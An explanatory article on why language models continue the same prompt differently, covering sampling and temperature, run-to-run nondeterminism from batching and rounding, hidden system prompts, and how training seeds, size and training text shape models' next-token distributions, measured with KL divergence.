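# Why different language models continue the same prompt differently, and what this shows about what they have learned

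## What happens when two models continue the same prompt?

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. The text a model receives is called the prompt, and the text it then produces is called the continuation. An assistant's reply is a continuation of the conversation so far. Two models often continue the same prompt differently. For example, when asked what caused the First World War, one assistant may begin with the system of alliances and another with the assassination in Sarajevo.

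When two models continue a prompt differently, the cause is sometimes a difference in knowledge, or even in understanding. But a single model will often give the same person two different answers within a minute, without having learned anything in between. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how a model produces a word from a prompt.

### From a prompt to the next word

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate that with 50,000 tokens to choose from at each step, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations twenty tokens long. A model predicts one token at a time instead of scoring all of these continuations. At each step, it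 computes a next-token distribution, which gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary coming next, given the text so far.

The computation runs through a neural network, now almost always a transformer, which consists of stacked layers of arithmetic. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers these layers use to multiply and add, and the weights stay the same when somebody types a prompt. The output of each layer changes with the prompt. It consists of a list of numbers, called activations, for each token position, and these lists together form the model's representation of the text at that layer. An operation called attention lets each position draw on the positions before it, so the list at the last position can reflect the whole prompt.

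From that last list, h, the model computes a score for each token i in the vocabulary:

z_i = w_i · h + b_i

Here w_i is a list of weights that belongs to token i, and b_i is a constant. The score is high when the two lists line up. Scores of this kind, called logits, can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

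p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives an example with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The scores for "all" (1.2), "the" (0.9), "your" (0.1) and "that" (−0.5) become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The model produces only a set of probabilities, so a separate procedure has to pick the next token. Greedy choice takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "your" would come up in about 15 of every 100 draws. Most chat systems sample, because greedy text tends to be bland and repetitive. A setting called temperature controls how likely sampling is to pick less probable tokens. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature increases the top token's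 probability and a high one makes the probabilities more even. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while at 10 it drops to 0.27, barely above the other three words. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so most software treats that setting as greedy choice.

Whatever token comes out joins the end of the text, and the whole process starts again with the longer text as input.

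Developers set a model's weights in stages. In the first, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and the training program adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. This stage produces a base model, which can continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. In post-training, developers train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, and then on pairs of replies in which people have marked one as better. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a request for help with embezzlement, where one reply warns that it is a felony and the other suggests fake expense reports. Post-training changes the same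 weights, so an assistant's probabilities after a given prompt differ from those of its base model.

### "The bank was"

In this invented example, two models, A and B, receive the prompt "The bank was". Only three next words are possible, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Next word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| closed | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| steep | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| robbed | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Under greedy choice, model A always continues with "closed" and model B with "steep". But the table shows that both models assign some probability to all three words, so they don't split cleanly into a model of money and a model of rivers. "Steep" is a real possibility for A, which greedy choice hides because it picks only the most probable word.

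Each model's word is then added to its own input. Model A now has to continue "The bank was closed", perhaps with "for the holiday", while model B has to continue "The bank was steep", which leads more naturally to mud and a rope. A page later, one text is about a long weekend and the other is about a riverside walk. Comparing the two pages would exaggerate the difference between the models, because from the second generated word onward they are no longer continuing the same text. Given "The bank was closed", model B might well write about the holiday too. A fair comparison at any later word requires giving both models identical text up to that point.

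Sampling also makes the models harder to compare. With one draw from each model, the chance that both produce the same word is 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.05, or 31.5 percent. Two draws from model A alone match only 44.5 percent of the time, so one pair of differing texts is weak evidence that the models differ. Stronger evidence requires many draws from each model, enough to show that one produces "closed" about three times as often as the other.

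Temperature also changes these figures, even though the models themselves stay the same. At 0.5, the probability of "closed" rises to 0.81 in model A and that of "steep" to 0.93 in model B, and single draws from the two match only 18 percent of the time. At 2, they match 34 percent of the time.

### Variation from run to run

Some of the variation between texts comes from running a single model more than once. Sampling is the obvious source, and its randomness can in principle be removed. Computers draw their random numbers from a deterministic formula, so, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, two copies of a model that start the formula from the same state and compute the same probabilities will produce the same text. Greedy choice involves no random draw, and Jurafsky and Martin state that it always generates exactly the same string for the same model and context.

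In practice, a model often continues the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test of this on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. They gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. Only two continuations appeared at that point, so the other differences among the 80 texts must have come later.

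The root cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. The post's example is 0.1 + 10^20 − 10^20. Adding the first two numbers first gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model's scores are sums of many products, and the order in which the hardware adds them depends on the batch size, which the user never sees. Servers process requests from many people together in batches, and the arithmetic routines split up their sums differently for small and large batches because that is faster. When traffic on the server changes, the batch size changes, and the scores shift very slightly. If two tokens were nearly tied for first place, the shift can swap them. After that, the inputs differ and the texts diverge.

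A server's output for the same prompt can vary because the other users' requests it handles at the same time vary. Given exactly the same set of requests, it would give exactly the same outputs. Many people instead attribute the variation to graphics chips, whose processors work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. But when the Thinking Machines team repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the results were identical to the last bit. When the team switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. These routines are slower. In a test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42, even after some tuning. Other developers have still taken up the approach, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a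 deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a very small model's top token for the same text processed alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19 percent). Repeating the run with the same batch changed nothing. All 62 changes came at steps where the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other, which was true of only 4.3 percent of steps. Small odds per token add up over a long answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, in a coarser number format, 53.8 percent of generated answers differed in at least one place between the two batch sizes.

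*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model's output can vary with the number and version of the chips as well as the batch size, and that the problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In these models, an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain, which can affect accuracy as well as wording.

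None of this would explain the difference between models A and B. In model A, "closed" leads "steep" by about 0.88 in score (the natural logarithm of 0.60 / 0.25), and in model B "steep" leads "closed" by about 1.32. Both leads are far larger than any at which the small model's top token changed. But when two real models pick different words and one of them had a near-tie, rounding alone could have caused the disagreement.

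Many users cannot set the temperature to zero. Anthropic's *Migration guide* notes that Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but its default, and *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a similar error for GPT-5 mini. With such models, the only way to distinguish a model's tendencies from chance is to sample many times.

### Settings around the model

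Two models, or two copies of one model, can also produce different texts because they received different inputs or ran under different settings, such as temperature. OpenAI's *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?*, a help page for developers, lists other settings and warns that a single extra space or hidden character in the prompt is enough to change the output.

The largest hidden difference is usually the system prompt, a block of instructions that the company operating an assistant places before the user's message. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the one for Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words, with instructions on matters ranging from the length of answers to the format of bullet points. Anthropic's *System prompts* page says that the Claude apps put such a prompt at the start of every conversation, that updates to it do not apply to developers who reach the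 model through its programming interface, and that chats with web search turned on use other versions. So the model receives a different prompt when a question is typed into the app than when a developer's program sends the same question. Search adds to the difference because the pages it finds become part of the input, and those pages may change from day to day.

Even a careful comparison can mislead if the models have different default settings. Suppose a developer sends a request to Claude Opus 4.8, then sends it again with only the model's name changed to Claude Opus 5. If the request doesn't specify a setting for "thinking", which is reasoning the model writes before its answer, the older model answers directly and the newer one thinks first. Anthropic documents this change of default, but someone who looked only at the two answers would attribute the whole difference to the models.

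### Differences between the models themselves

Now suppose that both models receive exactly the same text under the same settings, and that someone repeats the test until chance averages out. Any gap that remains, large or small, lies in the models: they have different next-token distributions for the same prompt, as A and B do for "The bank was". OpenAI treats this as a matter of course, telling developers that different models "will naturally produce different outputs, even with the same prompt and settings". This is the kind of difference that can reveal something about what a model has learned, and it can have several origins, often more than one at a time:

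- the training text, meaning which documents the developers collected, how they filtered them and in what proportions they mixed them
- size, usually counted in weights (developers often release a model family, a group of models that share a design and much of their training but come in several sizes)
- the seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data
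- the tokenizer, since two models may cut the same sentence into different pieces and so predict over different vocabularies; Anthropic's *Release notes* mention, for instance, that Claude Haiku 5.5 turns the same text into more tokens than Claude Haiku 4.5 did
- the architecture, which covers the type of network, the number and width of its layers, and how they connect
- post-training, where each developer has its own examples and its own idea of a good reply

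## How far apart are two models' predictions, and how much of that is chance?

As "The bank was" showed, the words two models pick reveal little about the probabilities behind them. A better comparison uses the next-token distributions themselves, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. When models A and B receive the same text, it is

KL(A, B) = Σ_i a_i · log₂(a_i / b_i)

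Here a_i and b_i are the probabilities that A and B assign to token i. Each logarithm compares the two probabilities for one token, and the sum averages these comparisons, weighting each by a_i. The result is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

Model A gives "closed" a probability of 0.60 and model B gives it 0.20, a ratio of 3. The ratio is also 3 for "robbed" (0.15 against 0.05), and it is 1/3 for "steep" (0.25 against 0.75). Since log₂ 3 is 1.585,

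KL(A, B) = 0.60 × 1.585 − 0.25 × 1.585 + 0.15 × 1.585 = 0.79 bits

The unit comes from data compression. A good predictor of text can also compress it, by giving short codes to likely words and long codes to unlikely ones. For words that model A produces, a code based on A's probabilities takes 1.353 bits per word on average, while a code based on B's takes 2.145. The KL divergence is the difference between the two, which is the average number of extra bits per word needed when the code uses B's probabilities instead of A's.

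KL divergence is generally not symmetric, although swapping A and B here gives 0.79 again because every ratio in this example is 3 or 1/3. Suppose B gave "robbed" a probability of 0.01 and "steep" 0.79. Then KL(A, B) would be 1.12 bits and KL(B, A) only 0.96. Model A would write "robbed" 15% of the time, and a code built on B's probabilities would need many extra bits each time. Model B would hardly ever write the word, so the disagreement about it has little effect on KL(B, A).

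### Scoring whole texts

The formula sums over a single list of tokens, so it works only if both models have the same vocabulary, as models from one family usually do. Models from different developers usually have different vocabularies. For example, one tokenizer may keep "riverbank" whole while another splits it into "river" and "bank", so the first model assigns a probability to a token that the second doesn't have.

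Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, got around this by scoring whole texts. However a model cuts up a fixed text, it assigns a probability to each token in turn, and the product of these is its probability for the text. The logarithm of that product is the log-likelihood:

ℓ(x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where y_1, y_2 and so on are the tokens of text x. No model has to write anything. The team took 10,000 passages of at most 1,024 bytes from the Pile, a large public collection of mostly English documents, and computed the log-likelihood of each one under 1,018 open models. Each model thus became a list of 10,000 numbers, its log-likelihood vector. They then subtracted each model's own average from its list, and after that each passage's average across the models. If q_i and q_j are the resulting lists for two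 models and N is the number of passages, then

KL(p_i, p_j) ≈ ‖q_i − q_j‖² / 2N

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance, here in 10,000 dimensions. The right-hand side is half the variance, across passages, of the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats, and multiplying by 1.4427 converts it to bits.

If d is the difference in log-likelihood on one text, the KL divergence is the average of d over texts that model i would produce. Each model's probabilities add up to 1 over all possible texts, so the average of e^(−d) is 1. When d is small, e^(−d) is close to 1 − d + d²/2, so the average of d is close to half the average of d². For similar models, that is almost the same as half the variance of d, which is why the variance can be used to approximate the KL divergence. The approximation gets worse as the models become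 less similar. For A and B it would give 0.65 bits instead of 0.79.

To check the shortcut, Oyama and colleagues compared it with a token-by-token estimate for 287 models that share a tokenizer. The two correlated at 0.90 across pairs of models.

Because the approximation is an ordinary distance, the models can be plotted on a map, one point each. On the map of the 1,018 models, those from the same family are mostly close together, and models specialised in computer code occupy a compact region. A simple regression on the coordinates predicted the models' average benchmark scores with a correlation of 0.976, although this may have been easier because closely related models appeared in both the training and test sets. To make figures comparable across experiments, the team divides each divergence by the average passage length of 972 bytes, since a passage's length in bytes doesn't depend on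 the tokenizer. By this measure, DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight base model and its chat version are 0.36 bits per byte apart.

The original method scores passages without a prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) extended it to fixed replies that follow a prompt, and mapped 552 models that way. A model's position on this map can change with the prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step" to every prompt, or repeating the prompt twice, shifted the models in broadly similar directions, and doing both shifted them by roughly the sum of the two separate shifts.

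### A scale in bits per byte

In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) used the same 10,000 passages to work out what counts as a large or small difference. Several of their comparisons use Pythia, a family of open base models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile, saving copies throughout training.

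| What differs | Models compared | Median KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training steps, in the last 50,000 | Pythia, five sizes | 0.011 |
| 1,000 training steps, in the first 50,000 | Pythia, five sizes | 0.067 |
| Seed | Pythia with 410 million weights, seven runs | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | 66 pairs, before and after | 0.40 |
| 8-bit quantization (coarser rounding of the weights, to save memory) | 50 much-downloaded models, before and after | 0.44 |
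| Size | Pythia, 410 million to 6.9 billion weights | 0.48 (range 0.15 to 1.7) |
| Two models of the same type | random pairs | 0.95 |
| Two models of any type | random pairs | 2.2 |

The passages carry about 0.71 bits of information per byte, judging by the model that predicts them best. The gap between two seeds is about a sixth of that. The gap between two models of any type is three times as large. A figure that high is better read as a distance on the map than as a literal number of extra bits, because the approximation is less accurate when either model predicts the passages poorly.

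The rows use different sets of models, so small gaps between them mean little. The median change is slightly larger for 8-bit quantization than for fine-tuning (0.44 against 0.40), but the mean change is larger for fine-tuning (1.5 against 0.80). Some fine-tuned models barely differ from their base model and others differ greatly, so no single figure describes the whole group.

A comparison inside one family is safer because the models below have the same training text and nearly the same design. The 410-million-weight Pythia differs by 0.11 bits per byte on average from copies trained with other seeds. It differs by 0.28 from the 1-billion-weight Pythia, 0.52 from the 1.4-billion one, 1.0 from the 2.8-billion one and 1.7 from the 6.9-billion one. The smallest change in size therefore shifts the predictions about two and a half times as much as the chance effect of changing the seed. The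 reasons are covered in the section on size.

A gap of 0.11 bits per byte can still change what a model writes. The invented models A and B differ by 0.79 bits on a word that takes up about seven bytes with its space, which is also roughly 0.11 bits per byte. That is enough for one to write about money and the other about a river. Between real models, though, the gap varies from token to token. Two seeds give almost identical predictions on many tokens and differ by far more than the average on others.

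### How runs drift apart and back together

To study chance alone, researchers need models that differ only in the seed. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained Pythia with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, which makes ten runs per size with the originals. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel took five of the ten at each size and computed the KL divergence between the models' next-token distributions at 4,662 positions in text from the Pile that was not in the training set. They repeated this for copies saved at many points in training and found four phases in how the divergence changed.

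Until about step 16, the runs make similar predictions because none of them has learned much, and the starting weights leave every token about equally likely. Between steps 16 and 256, their predictions converge sharply. The models learn how often each token occurs in the training text and predict those frequencies whatever the context, and the frequencies are the same for every seed. From step 256 to about step 2,000, the models begin to use context, and their predictions diverge sharply. After that, the predictions slowly converge again until training ends at step 143,000, at least in the larger models.

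Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the first three phases take up less than 2 percent of training. During roughly the same steps, the training program gradually raises the learning rate, which sets how far it adjusts the weights at each step. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that this schedule may account for some of the early pattern. The turn at step 2,000 also coincides with the appearance of induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. The researchers suggest that induction heads may steady the training, but the only evidence so far is that they appear at the same time as the turn.

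Models in the first phase also already favor some tokens over others, and which ones they favor depends on the random seed. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed strings of 1,024 random tokens to untrained networks with 1.2 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. With one seed, the same token was the top prediction for 6.35 percent of the strings, while with another seed a different token was the top prediction for 10.2 percent. A token can rank first that often by tiny margins, so the distribution may still be nearly flat. But traces of these first preferences survive training, and the team could use them to tell apart trained models that differed only in their starting weights.

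In the third phase, every run keeps getting better at predicting the text, yet the runs grow less alike. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in the training text, "closed" and "steep" each follow "The bank was" 40 percent of the time, and "robbed" follows it 20 percent of the time. Early on, two runs reflect only general word frequencies, and both give "closed" a probability of 0.70, "steep" 0.10 and "robbed" 0.20. The KL divergence between them is zero, and each is 0.48 bits from the text. Then both begin to use the context. One arrives at model A's probabilities, 0.12 bits from the text, and the other at model B's, 0.44 bits from it. Both are now closer to the text, but their remaining errors differ, so the KL divergence between them has risen from zero to 0.79 bits.

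Fehlauer and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they tested whether the models gave more probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. They could check only the later phases in MultiBERT, a set of models that fill in missing words instead of continuing a text, because no copies from early in training exist. The MultiBERT runs also moved apart and then slowly back together.

### Where the seed matters most

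By the end of training, runs agree well on common tokens and on function words such as "the", "she" and "must", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagree more than they did before training. In Fehlauer and colleagues' sample, the gap between runs' predictions is more than 200 times as large for some tokens as for others. The runs make nearly the same predictions for pieces such as "ied" and "'t", which the preceding letters almost determine, and differ most on fragments such as "LEY" and "äll".

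The most likely explanation is the number of training examples. The word "of" occurs millions of times, so the order of those examples makes little difference. A surname may occur only a few dozen times, and the seed determines when those examples arrive and what state the weights are in by then. Content words also tend to come at points where many different words would fit. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared Pythia's predictions with the actual frequencies of next tokens in the Pile. Among contexts that occur at least 10,000 times, the largest model tested (12 billion weights) tended to fit the frequencies worse where the text was more varied (rank correlation 0.81). So even plentiful examples don't determine a model's probabilities very well when many continuations are plausible.

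The fourth phase hardly happens in the smallest models, which finish about as far apart as they started. The larger models' predictions converge again, and they converge faster the larger the models are. This makes sense if larger models get closer to the text's frequencies. Izzo measures the gap between two distributions by halving the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which gives 0.50 for models A and B. By that measure, two models that are each within 0.01 of the text's frequencies can't be more than 0.02 apart. Small models stay further from those frequencies, so their predictions can differ more. Their predictions for individual contexts also fluctuate more during training.

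Izzo used the runs with different seeds to measure how much of a model's error is due to chance. At 70 million weights, two runs differ from each other more, on average, than either differs from the text's frequencies. At the two larger sizes compared, they differ from each other less than from those frequencies. So as models grow, a larger share of the remaining error is common to all runs.

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, tested how the seed affects a model through its starting weights and through the order of its training text. They trained models of 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, had each model continue the openings of web pages, and trained a classifier to tell which of three models had written a text. The classifier was right 46.1 percent of the time when both starting weights and order varied, and 39.9 percent when only the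 starting weights varied, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. Order had the stronger effect on how often particular words came up. The same method could tell six model families apart 85 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing, so differences between seeds are harder to detect than differences between families. In longer runs of a trillion tokens, the differences between seeds became even harder to detect as training went on.

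*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also suggests that order matters somewhat more, in Pythia models with 160 million weights. However, it tracked which kinds of training text influenced the models, not what the models wrote.

Training with the same seed doesn't guarantee the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes a rerun of the 160-million-weight Pythia with the original starting weights, data order and version of the training code, but on 8 graphics chips instead of 32. Using fewer chips changes the order in which numbers are added, and the resulting rounding differences build up over 143,000 training steps. The paper measured how similar two models were by how much of a trait one picked up when trained on the other's outputs. By that measure, the rerun was about as close to the original as a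 model with the same starting weights and a different data order.

### Stable scores and failed runs

Two models can get the same benchmark score while answering many of the questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues gave their models multiple-choice tests such as ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and found that models of the same size had similar accuracy whatever their seed. But the models agreed only moderately on individual questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, settled at about 0.5. Kappa is 0 when two models agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If a test has four options per question and the models use each equally often, chance agreement is 25 percent, and a kappa of 0.5 means that they pick the same option on 62.5 percent of the questions and differ on the other 37.5 percent.

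Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the model with 410 million weights, had sudden jumps in training loss, the average penalty for a prediction, and their test scores dropped. Statistics of their weights had departed from the normal pattern long before the scores fell. But the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to reliably forecast a run's final performance from those statistics.

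Kishino and colleagues left out both failed seeds, so their 0.12 bits per byte describes only successful runs. Fehlauer and colleagues list seed 3 among their five seeds. If their average for 410 million weights includes that failed run, successful runs of that size agree more closely than their curve shows, which would strengthen their conclusion about size.

Not all researchers find that scores are stable. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly across seeds in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, even when the data order stayed the same. The disagreement is partly about how much variation counts as a lot. In the models that Suzuki and colleagues trained, three seeds scored within 0.8 points of each other on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, but 3.6 points apart on OpenBookQA, a smaller set of science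 questions. A gap of 3.6 points hardly matters when comparing models that differ tenfold in size, but it is a serious problem for a researcher testing whether a new design is a point or two better than an old one.

These experiments all use small base models. The evidence for the four phases comes from Pythia models with at most 410 million weights, tested on a few thousand tokens of English text from the one corpus they were trained on. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten larger models with 7 billion weights each, trained from different seeds, but the saved copies are not public. The trend with size suggests that two versions of a current commercial assistant trained from different seeds would make more similar predictions than two small Pythias do, but nobody has published the runs that would test this.

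## How does the training text change what a model writes?

Two base models of the same design and size will still continue a prompt differently if they learned from different text. The reason lies in the penalty that the training program applies to each prediction. Take one context, such as "The bank was", and let f_i be the share of its occurrences in the training text that token i follows. If the model gives that token a probability of p_i, its average penalty in this context is

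−Σ_i f_i · log₂ p_i

This average penalty is lowest when every p_i equals f_i. Otherwise it exceeds the minimum by KL(f, p), so lowering it means moving the model's next-token distribution closer to the frequencies in the text.

Suppose model A got its probabilities from newspapers and model B from walking guides. A third model learns from both, and newspapers supply three of every four occurrences of "The bank was". Training pulls this model towards the weighted average of A's and B's probabilities: 0.50 for "closed", 0.375 for "steep" and 0.125 for "robbed". Greedy choice would still give "closed", but sampling would give "steep" 1.5 times as often as it does for A. The weights depend on how often each source contains this phrase, and a source's overall size matters only because it affects that count, so walking guides could make up 1 percent of a corpus and still supply most of what a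 model learns about riverbanks.

Most prompts longer than a few words never occur in the training text, but training still affects how a model continues them because the same weights handle every context. An adjustment to the model's predictions after "the slope was steep" also shifts its probabilities after "the bank was". Researchers have no formula for predicting which contexts will affect each other in this way, so they have to train models on different texts and compare them.

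Models trained only on old text are an extreme case. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares ten models, nine of them with training text that ends between 1875 and 1930. All ten needed 19 to 42 percent more bits per byte for text from after their own cutoff date than for text from before it, although the later text may also have been harder to predict for other reasons. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, Talkie-1930 was the best at assigning probabilities to answers from the period. Some models trained on modern text did worse than random guessing on the longer answers, because they gave modern wording a higher probability than the authentic wording.

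But some modern models can write in an older style when the prompt calls for it. In the same test, text from Kimi K3, a recent general-purpose model, missed the intended date by only 7 years, compared with 13 for the version of Talkie trained to follow instructions and about 105 for Qwen2.5 7B, a small modern model. The training text strongly affects what a model writes by default, but has less effect on what it can be prompted to write.

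### How much do word frequencies explain?

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, asked how much of a model's test performance follows from something as crude as how often each word occurs in its training text. Let Q(w) be the frequency of word w in a test and P(w) its frequency in the corpus. Their measure is

UCE = −Σ_w Q(w) · log₂ P(w)

Unigram cross-entropy (UCE) is the average number of bits per word needed to encode the test with a code based on word frequencies in the corpus. A word that occurs once per million words in the corpus takes 19.9 bits each time it appears in the test. If it were ten times as common in the corpus, it would take 16.6 bits.

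The team trained models of three sizes, from 400 million to 3.4 billion weights, on four web corpora and gave them ten multiple-choice tests. In such tests, a program attaches each possible answer to the question and takes the one with the highest probability as the model's choice, so the model doesn't have to write anything. On every test, the corpus with the lower UCE produced the more accurate model. FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered for educational pages, did best on science questions. C4, an older corpus with a weaker reputation, did best on HellaSwag and PIQA, which both test common sense. All the corpora contained nearly all the words in the tests, so the difference between them was how often the words occurred.

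Corpora differ in many ways besides word frequency, so the team also ran a selection experiment within single corpora. They ranked the documents in FineWeb-Edu by how well their words matched seven of the tests, then trained new models on 70 billion tokens from the best-matching 20 percent. At 1.3 billion weights, these models had an average accuracy of 61.9 percent on the seven tests, compared with 59.1 percent for models trained on random documents. On four other tests, the gain was 0.8 points, which is within the spread between seeds. In a second corpus, DCLM, they kept progressively smaller shares of the documents, and accuracy on the matched tests rose almost linearly, by about 14 points for each bit that UCE fell. Accuracy on the other tests showed no such trend.

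This kind of selection uses the tests' own words, so the gains are an upper limit on what a developer could expect without knowing the tests. Leaked test questions explain only a small part of the gains. In one pair of runs on DCLM, the gain fell from 4.1 to 3.4 points after the team removed documents that shared long strings of words with the tests.

The models may have learned more than word frequencies. A document that uses the words of a science exam is usually about science, so choosing documents by their words also chooses them by subject and style. UCE also fails to predict which corpus produces the best model on tasks where word choice matters little, such as arithmetic and BLiMP, a grammar test that pairs a correct sentence with a slightly altered, incorrect one.

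### An encyclopaedia against everyday speech

In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) found that one of the clearest effects of training text was on grammar. They compared the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with the BabyLM corpus, a mixture of speech to children, dialogue, simple Wikipedia articles and other text. Britannica articles in their sample average 1,089 words, compared with 8.6 for BabyLM documents, and Britannica's sentences are nearly three times as long.

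The team trained the same set of models on 10 million words from each corpus, then repeated this with 37 million. The set included "teacher" models with 360 or 705 million weights and smaller "student" models with 58 million. Some students learned from the text alone, while others also learned to match the predictions of two teachers trained on the same corpus, a technique called distillation. Ten pairs of models and two seeds gave 20 comparisons for each test.

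BabyLM produced the better model on BLiMP in all 20 comparisons. Britannica produced the better model in 18 of 20 on Entity Tracking, which tests whether a model can pick the correct final state after reading a short text about objects being moved between boxes. The scores below, in percent, are for students distilled from the standard pair of teachers, with one of the two seeds.

| Test | Britannica, 10M words | BabyLM, 10M words | Britannica, 37M words | BabyLM, 37M words |
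|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 64.7 | 71.8 | 66.0 | 76.3 |
| BLiMP Supplement (more grammar) | 46.6 | 56.8 | 51.1 | 56.8 |
| EWoK (basic world knowledge) | 49.8 | 50.1 | 50.4 | 51.2 |
| Entity Tracking | 37.1 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 17.1 |

Averaged over both seeds, models trained on BabyLM scored higher than those trained on Britannica on BLiMP, a grammar test, by 7.6 points at the smaller budget and 10.6 at the larger one. Models trained on Britannica scored higher on Entity Tracking, by 19.6 points at the smaller budget and 4.9 at the larger one. Neither corpus was better on both tests, and anyone who ran only BLiMP would have picked BabyLM every time.

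The grammar result is solid for these two corpora. The Entity Tracking result is harder to interpret, because guessing would score 20 percent. At 37 million words, the Britannica student is barely above that level and the BabyLM student is below it, so neither can be said to track entities, and they differ only in which wrong answers they pick. The one large gap, at 10 million words, is largely due to distillation, which raised the Britannica student from 26.1 to 37.1 percent and lowered the BabyLM student from 23.1 to 14.8, for reasons nobody has explained. Without distillation, Britannica led by 3 points with one seed and BabyLM led by 6.5 with the other.

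Each corpus also had its own tokenizer, and BabyLM's produced 1.37 times as many tokens for the same number of words, so the BabyLM models trained for longer. When Vaira and colleagues cut that training to match, BabyLM kept its lead on grammar in all four models they retrained, and Britannica kept its lead on Entity Tracking in three. They suggest that long passages about a single subject resemble the Entity Tracking texts more than short remarks do. That is plausible, but the two corpora differ in sentence length, subject, period and formality, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

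### Editing the text and training again

A more precise method is to change only one thing in a corpus. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the training text and copies of the models saved during training. They took early copies of the models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, edited the text that came next in training, and resumed training on the edited text.

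In their first experiment, they picked facts that the model had learned during that stretch, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They then replaced every document that mentioned both halves of one of these facts, between 0.5 and 4.7 percent of the documents. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but it stayed at least 30 points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. The learning disappeared only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half, up to 44 percent of the text. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case. When they instead moved documents that mentioned both halves into an earlier stretch, the model learned more of the facts early.

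Exam questions often don't contain two names to search for, so the team instead replaced the 1,000 documents that best matched each question's keywords. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the smaller model's accuracy on questions it had learned fell from 90 to 48 percent. The original run had answered all of these questions correctly, but accuracy was only 90 percent after retraining on exactly the same text, because retraining doesn't reproduce the same model. The team therefore repeated every run at least three times.

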